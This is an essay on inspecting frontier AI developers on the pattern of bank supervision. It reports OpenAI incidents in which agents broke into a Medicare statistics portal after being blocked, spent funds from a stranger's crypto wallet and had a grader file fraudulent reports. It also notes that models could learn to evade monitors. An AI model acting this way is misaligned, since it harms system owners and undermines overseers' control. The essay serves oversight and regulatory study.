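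Anthropic's policy requires reviewers to have no financial interest in the company and says they shouldn't depend entirely on developers for their income. The company selects them, subject to the trust's approval. Banks usually choose their own skilled person too, but the FCA approves the choice and sets the questions. By the time of Anthropic's August report, the trust had not used its power to demand an outside review. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought it should at least do so next time. METR published reviews of two sections anyway, 67 and 83 days after the report came out. Anthropic aims to publish a new report every three to six months, so the second review was available for only part of the time the report was current.

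### Filters that were switched off for contractors

The August report also disclosed the clearest known case of a safeguard that existed but did not operate. From May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record-keeping, so no reviewer would have received a warning. Outside suppliers vetted the contractors, and many of those suppliers could not have screened out even a fairly unsophisticated attacker.

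Anthropic later had one of its models search everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the remaining 440 came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is somewhat reassuring, but it does not show how many dangerous conversations the model missed. Estimating that would require reading a random sample of the conversations it did not flag.

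No test of the filters' strength would have found this fault, because such tests examine only filters that are running. Anthropic reported in October that its automated system for attacking the filters beat the best human attackers in 23 of 24 contests and drew the other, across eight questions and three generations of filters. Reading the documents would not have revealed the fault either, because the February Risk Report left the contractor platforms out of its analysis.

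An inspector could have found the gap by asking for a list of every route by which anyone can reach a model, then asking which routes the filters cover. The same method would have exposed TD Bank's unmonitored transfers. She could have confirmed the answer in a day by sending a question the filters should block through each route. But Anthropic had not thought of the contractor platforms as a place where this risk could arise, so its list might have omitted them. The inspector would have done better to build her own list from invoices and access records.

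In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic about a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had gained access to models beyond their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, which ran without the biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the access had been open for several weeks before anybody noticed.

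Anthropic revised its February assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low" and said the discovery pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Banks seldom volunteer such corrections. The correction also gives a rough idea of how much to trust a developer's first assessment, since the February one was wrong about a gap that was already open when Anthropic wrote it.

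Anthropic also had its Mythos 5 model review the report's draft on misalignment for honesty, giving it access to internal messages, documents and code. After 24 minutes the model judged the draft largely faithful, but found one section more reassuring than the full record supported. It also objected that Anthropic had removed all mention of an incident the model considered among the most informative. A model has an obvious conflict of interest in reviewing an assessment of models like itself, but this one had read more of the company's internal record than any outside official has. Anthropic called its criticisms fair and published them with the report.

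### OpenAI's 19 cases

In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then began to publish cases in which its agents had acted without authorisation. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reported the first cases under a new disclosure framework in September. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) added that the company was introducing a process for staff to report safety problems internally. By mid-October the list had reached 19 cases, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

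Most of the incidents happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one that OpenAI rated critical, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked its access. In another, which happened on 26 June and which OpenAI discovered in September, a model that was supposed to complete a test spent money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. In its written reasoning, the model had questioned whether it had permission, then decided that the funds were effectively abandoned.

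The hospital case also exposed a weak control. A second AI model graded the agent's work but did not consistently mark the unauthorised access as wrong. Developers train models partly by rewarding work that a grader approves, so approving a break-in can train the next model to attempt one. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, thinks something like this may explain the Hugging Face attack. On 6 October a grader tried to file fraudulent reports on an evaluation.

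OpenAI's repairs indicate what an inspector could have found beforehand, even though she could not have predicted that a particular agent would go after hospital statistics. The company has since cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, and has extended its monitoring to all of that traffic. So in the spring, agents could reach the internet from places that OpenAI did not fully monitor. An inspector could have seen this from a diagram of where agents ran, what each could reach and who was watching, without understanding how the models think. She could also have tested the graders by picking 50 approved pieces of work at random and reading how the agent had done them. If one in ten involved a forbidden step, she would have had a more than 99% chance of seeing at least one.

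The published list covers only a small part of the problem. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations of misaligned agent activity by 26 September. Parekh's *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (2026) relays an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes. These figures count different things, and many of the episodes may be trivial, but the companies decide which of them become public cases.

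The counts also can't be used to rank developers, just as suspicious activity reports can't be used to rank banks, because a company that searches billions of old records will find more misbehaviour than one that doesn't look. Anthropic had incidents of its own in test environments run by outside partners. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes wider monitoring of its internal agents, new controls to stop employees from accidentally running them with weaker protections, and a set of practices for partners. It would be a mistake to treat these two companies as the most dangerous because they have published the most.

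There is some evidence that OpenAI's decisions changed as well as its paperwork. thezvi relays a journalist's report, based on an interview with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and put a larger project on hold until new safeguards were ready. A pause sets a developer back against its competitors, so it is harder to fake than a new policy. But the pause came after the incidents, and OpenAI decided when it should end.

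### The Medicare portal

The best documented incident took place in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released to parliament. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. After failing to get private data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which is responsible for the Medicare health scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records.

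| Delay | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Before OpenAI documented the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| Before OpenAI told Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Before the prime minister's office heard | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

The longest delay was a failure of monitoring, and the same inspection that would have exposed the other unwatched agents might have shortened it. The 29-day delay came from a failure of procedure, which an inspector could have tested in an afternoon by asking OpenAI's security staff whom they would call, and how soon, if an agent entered a foreign government's computer. OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public, and staff there did not see the message for almost 36 hours. An inspection of OpenAI could have revealed that it had no better contact, but not how often Services Australia checked that inbox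 or how slowly the Australian government would pass on the news.

Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The government set up a taskforce and may introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

The American state laws would probably have done little here. Their deadlines of 15 days and 72 hours start only once a developer knows of an incident, so they would not have covered the first 54 days, and they give developers no incentive to look harder. California's definition of a critical safety incident also turns mainly on death, injury or a materially higher risk of catastrophe. When an agent enters a government system and takes some statistics, a control has failed, but the agent has not clearly caused any of these. A bank supervisor would want to hear about such a case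 because it gave warning before any disaster occurred.

### What the Federal Trade Commission has asked for

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has used an old power to seek information that the newer laws do not provide. On 14 October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents on safety incidents, as *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) first reported. *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relays the details from Curi's unnamed source. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing material and privacy policies. The FTC also plans to question executives and send demands to other AI organisations.

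These documents could answer questions that published frameworks leave open. Dated emails would show whether engineers had warned that agents were running without monitoring, and who decided to continue. Test results would show what Anthropic knew about its models' abilities when it rewrote the weapons threshold. At TD Bank, similar documents revealed that executives had seen four presentations about a monitoring gap without telling regulators.

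But the FTC's demands arrived four months after most of the incidents, and its investigation concerns harm to consumers, not the safety of the controls. An agency that polices deception compares what a company promised with what it did. That gives a developer a reason to keep its promises, but also to make fewer of them. Anthropic already describes the targets in its safety roadmap as public goals rather than hard commitments. It adopted that wording months before the investigation began, so fear of the FTC can't explain it, but a lawyer who read the 50-page demand would be unlikely to advise the company to return to hard commitments.

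## How far the template fits frontier AI

American officials have no routine power to inspect frontier developers. Several proposals would create one, mostly modelled on bank supervision. Critics think lawsuits, mandatory tests, licences or stronger public defences would work better.

### Proposals for supervising developers

At first, the supervisors that Wills proposes might do little more than pass one developer's good practices on to the others. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or revoke a licence. In a fuller article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should use supervision only if no other form of regulation can achieve the goal, if the goal matters more than the danger of giving officials so much discretion, and if supervision could succeed. Wills thinks frontier AI meets all three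 conditions.

A more intensive version would assign each developer a permanent team of supervisors, who would receive a constant flow of data and conduct deeper examinations from time to time. Bank supervision is probably a better model for this than nuclear power, where American inspectors have offices inside the power stations. Nuclear inspectors watch physical processes, whereas most evidence about a bank is in documents, data and conversations that officials can examine remotely, and AI developers are more like banks in this respect. Continuous access matters because the danger can rise between releases, when a company uses a new model for its own research.

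Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover companies rather than particular models. They suggest, as an illustration, covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Laws that select models by the computing power used in training can miss capable ones. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding because it used more computing power on each answer. Rules about models also miss dangers elsewhere in a company, such as a stolen algorithm or a saboteur on the staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the regulation should be, which could range from simple disclosure to something like nuclear inspection.

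*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators start with broad principles, such as reducing risks to an acceptable level, and closely monitor how developers apply them. Regulators would replace some of the principles with specific rules as they learned what worked. American nuclear regulation, by contrast, started with specific rules and later added a more principle-based approach.

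Schuett and colleagues' argument depends on officials finding it easier to judge a developer's safety practices than to prescribe them. That is plausible, since a critic can spot a hole in an argument without being able to write a better one. But American meat inspectors could not judge the safety plans of plants they checked every day. Schuett and colleagues accept that more rules might be better if good safety measures already existed and outsiders could improve them as well as developers can.

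*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) applies management-based regulation to AI in general. Coglianese and Crum think fixed rules suit AI poorly because its uses vary so much. A ban on using racial data, for example, would not stop a model from learning to discriminate by postcode. Under their proposal, companies would have to keep people in charge of managing the risks, and regulators could add specific rules where the right answer is clear. The paper cites falls in pollution and foodborne illness under similar requirements, but warns that without audits companies may "go through the motions". Many of the pollution measures probably paid for themselves, but holding back a profitable model would not.

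### Who would do the inspecting

Some proposals would have private bodies inspect developers' controls. *The FRONTIER Act*, a bill from Rep. Trahan's office, would license independent organisations to assess whether the largest developers' frameworks, governance and monitoring are adequate. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the bill would also require incident reports and create an emergency power.

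Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, prefers an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American brokers under SEC supervision. Every frontier developer would have to join. The body's examiners would audit models throughout their lives, including those used only internally. A government agency would approve the body's rules and could impose rules of its own. Google and the head of its AI laboratory, Demis Hassabis, have backed versions of this idea, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly helped develop another.

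Developers might write weak rules for themselves. ARI, an advocacy group, says developers have already backslid on safety over the past year and should not set the standards alone. Thomas would give independent members a majority on the governing board. But a new independent member would also need the support of most of the industry members, so developers could jointly block anyone they expected to be strict.

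### The case for other approaches

Liability has an advantage over all of these schemes because no official has to recognise good management in advance. A developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to find the cheapest way to prevent it. Liability works best for common harms whose victims can identify the cause. But if a developer worth $500 billion causes an accident that costs $5 trillion, it can pay for at most a tenth of the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it much too little reason to prevent the accident. Wills also doubts that traditional liability can deal with society-wide risks. Liability can be combined with oversight of risk controls. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required safety plans and let the attorney general seek damages if a developer's carelessness led to a disaster.

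Mandatory testing would produce evidence about the model itself rather than the company's paperwork. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out weaknesses in one testing plan. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate each model before release, but it could not block a release, and a developer could release a model if the evaluation missed a deadline. If developers release 30 models a year and each evaluation occupies a team for four weeks, two teams working 50 weeks a year can evaluate only 25, and the other five could be released unevaluated. A test just before release also comes too late for risks that arise while the developer is using the model internally.

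Licensing would let officials stop a release. In 2023 GovAI's *Frontier AI Regulation* suggested that the right regime might include licensing, and an author at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience thinks it will probably be necessary, alongside liability and rules to protect competition. Wills's scheme also includes a licence, but differs mainly in supervising developers after they receive it. Without that supervision, a licensing authority's knowledge of a developer goes out of date after it grants the licence.

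Societal resilience means making hospitals, power grids and other targets harder to attack, whoever built the AI. It would protect people against developers that no domestic supervisor can inspect. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would deserve massive investment if dangerous abilities spread to many companies, though they expect the most advanced developers to need special oversight even then. Defenders also need advance warning of dangerous abilities. According to Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release in April 2026 and gave selected organisations early access so that they could repair their software. A supervisor with access to internal test results could have warned defenders even if Anthropic had chosen not to.

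Officials learn little from any of these alternatives about what happens inside a developer before something goes wrong. That supports Wills's view that supervision is necessary, although it doesn't show that supervision would succeed.

### Comparing the conditions

A supervisor's chances of success depend on what there is to measure, how many firms there are and how much power it has over them. The pairings in this table are inferences from the record of British and American supervision, and some are close judgment calls.

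| Condition | Closest regime | What follows for an AI supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Whether officials can measure the harm | Anti-money-laundering | Inspect the controls, and plant test cases to find what they miss |
| Past failures to learn from | Gambling | Study individual cases, and don't rely on overall ratings that nobody can test |
| An agreed quantity like bank capital | Anti-money-laundering | Measure how much activity each safeguard covers |
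| Number of firms | Prudential supervision of the largest banks | Give each developer its own team |
| Speed of change | Anti-money-laundering at fast-growing banks such as Monzo | Inspect when something changes, not once a year |
| The regulator's expertise and pay | Prudential supervision of the largest banks | Pay some specialists close to industry rates |
| Credible sanctions | Gambling | Create penalties between a fine and a shutdown |
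| Risks created before release | Prudential supervision | Examine internal systems as well as finished products |

Successful misuse of AI resembles money laundering because it may leave no trace with the company. A developer can count the dangerous requests that its filters blocked, but not the ones it failed to recognise. Wagman (2026), drawing on anti-money-laundering work, wants an international scheme modelled on FATF that would assess real-world outcomes. But FATF's own effectiveness grades mostly reflect how controls operate, so copying them would not solve the problem of undetected misuse.

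The shortage of past failures may be the hardest problem to fix. Researchers were able to test bank examiners' ratings against about 550 bank failures. If officials inspected five AI developers twice a year for a decade, they would have 100 inspections and hopefully no catastrophe to compare them with. They could still test their judgement on smaller events by recording, after each inspection, how likely they thought a particular safeguard was to fail within six months, then checking whether it did. This would show whether supervisors can predict ordinary faults, but not whether they can predict a disaster.

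Training compute, the measure that AI laws mostly use, can't absorb losses as bank capital does, and supervisors can't use it to decide when to step in. Tarullo observes that even in banking, Congress never specified how safe supervisors should make banks, so people can blame supervisors for almost any failure. An AI supervisor would have the same vague task and no capital ratio to rely on. It could at least measure coverage, such as the share of a developer's AI agents that the developer's software monitors. TD Bank's supervisors would have learned a great deal from the equivalent figure for its transactions. But a developer could reach 100% coverage with software that catches very little.

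The small number of firms is the condition most favourable to supervision. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier developers in the United States. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working full time on each of the eight largest banks. Thomas puts the cost of a high-quality AI engineer at about $1 million a year. At that rate, 20 people for each of five developers would cost $100 million a year, or 2% of the developers' research spending if each spent only $1 billion, the threshold Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest. The total would be lower in practice because most of the staff would cost less than such an engineer.

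Even with so few firms, a dedicated team for each would not be enough. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, which borrows from the bank reforms after 2008, warns that reviewing models one at a time can miss a danger building up across the industry.

Money alone may not close the gap in expertise. Wills thinks governments can attract talented people by offering them public service and real authority. Thomas prefers an industry body, partly because he doubts that Congress would ever let civil servants earn $1 million. The UK's AI Security Institute has broken every safeguard it has tested, so a government can find people who are good at attacking models. But judging a developer's whole argument about a risk takes other skills, and nobody has shown that an agency can hire enough people with those skills.

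AI supervisors would also have to work faster than bank supervisors do. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) describes bank supervisors' planning as traditionally annual and manual, with most priorities carried over from the year before. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors took nearly a year to lower its governance rating, and a frontier developer can release several models in that time. A new model, a new internal use or access for a new group of people should each prompt an inspection.

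The federal government has already forced Anthropic to withdraw models, so the threat of a forced withdrawal is more credible than the Gambling Commission's threat to suspend a large operator. But no regulator will force a developer to withdraw a model because staff read some alerts late. For failures like that, the FCA's ban on new high-risk accounts at Monzo is a better precedent. An AI supervisor could similarly stop a developer from giving its agents internet access until the system for monitoring them passed a test.

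An inspector at an AI developer has to check the behavior of both the staff and the models, a difficulty that casinos and banks have mostly not faced. A separate Systemic Risk Centre (2025) analysis of banks that use AI notes that supervisors try to control the banks, which must in turn control their AI. Some of OpenAI's agents got past blocks on websites they had no permission to enter, whereas a casino's software does not look for ways around the casino's policy.

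### Inspecting one safeguard

Suppose a developer called Larch runs thousands of AI agents for its own research. In its safety framework, Larch promises that software will monitor every action the agents take on the internet, and that an employee will review each serious alert within an hour. An inspector spends three weeks on this one safeguard.

She starts with its design. She reads Larch's analysis of what its agents might do wrong, its definition of a serious alert and the record of who can change the monitor's settings. She then interviews the engineer who built the monitor and, separately, an engineer who uses the agents every day. Both say an agent keeps working while its alert waits for review. At one action every six seconds, it can take 600 more actions in an hour. So Larch could keep its promise and still learn of a break-in only after it was over.

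The inspector asks Larch to pause an agent until somebody has read its alert. Larch replies that this would slow its research, and Wills accepts that overly vigorous supervisors could impede useful innovation. In this case the inspector can estimate the slowdown. With 2,000 serious alerts a week and an average wait of 20 minutes, the agents would lose about 670 hours of work a week, which is less than 0.1% of the total if they work a million hours. The effect on research could be greater if the alerts cluster on the most important projects. Delaying a release by a month would set Larch back far more, so the inspector should need much stronger evidence before asking for that.

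Next, she checks whether the safeguard works as promised. The monitor recorded 46 million actions in the past month, but a separate team's network logs show 50 million, so the monitor missed 8% of them. She uses cloud-computing bills and a list of access keys to trace the missing four million to a group of test machines that nobody had connected to the monitor.

These records are sensitive, and Wills warns that access to such information would make supervisors a target for hackers. The inspector doesn't need the model's weights or Larch's training methods for this inspection, and she can read the logs on Larch's computers without taking copies. But anyone who steals her letter will learn which machines are unmonitored, so the regulator has to guard the letter closely and publish nothing about the gap until Larch has closed it.

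She picks 200 serious alerts at random and finds that staff reviewed 170 of them within the hour. She also reads their notes to check that the reviews were careful. Then she reads 300 random actions that raised no alert and finds nothing wrong. This is weak evidence because, by the same arithmetic as for a clean record of releases, up to 1% of the unflagged actions could still be serious violations, or about 460,000 a month. She would do better to search for agents that entered a site after it had blocked them, or that used a password nobody had given them.

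Outside testers can check what the monitor misses. They plant 100 forbidden actions among ordinary work on the monitored machines, without warning the staff who review alerts. The monitor flags 80, and staff review 68 of those within the hour. If forbidden actions are equally common on the unmonitored machines, Larch promptly reviews only about 63% of forbidden actions across all its machines.

The unwatched machines and the late reviews break Larch's own promise, and she can prove both with counts and dates. But she has to judge whether a monitor that flags 80% of forbidden actions is good enough, because the framework gives no figure. Skinner (2025) complains that American bank agencies have made major political choices through discretion rather than legislation, and an AI supervisor could do the same. The supervisor should have to give reasons for each finding and let the company appeal,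 ultimately to a court, as Thomas proposes. After testing several developers, it could publish a minimum detection rate, the sort of move from principles towards rules that Schuett and colleagues expect.

The safeguard's effect on harm is easier to test in frontier AI than in gambling. Daniel's casino can't repeat his year to see what would have happened without the safeguard, but Larch can give the same agent the same tasks with and without it. The testers build a closed copy of part of the internet, including some poorly protected government websites. They run 1,000 tasks with a monitor that can stop the agents, then the same 1,000 with a monitor that only records them. If agents break into a site 20 times when the monitor only records and four times when it can stop them, the safeguard prevents about 80% of the break-ins in the experiment.

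The real figure could be quite different. An agent may behave better if it recognises the copy as a test, and the copy contains only the weaknesses that the testers thought of. If Larch also trains its models on the monitor's alerts, the next model could learn to break in without triggering them.

Suppose Larch fixes everything and passes a second inspection three months later. The inspector would have good evidence that one safeguard works on the machines she knows about against familiar kinds of misconduct by current models. She would not know whether the next model could evade it, whether an engineer had connected a new unmonitored machine the day after the inspection, or whether Larch's other safeguards work. Preventing break-ins at practice websites is also only indirect evidence about whether the safeguard would prevent a catastrophe.

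Larch would like to tell customers that the regulator had found its agents safe. That could give customers the same false reassurance that the FSA took from PwC's report on HBOS. The regulator should therefore state which models, machines and dates the result covers, and cancel it when Larch starts using a new model.
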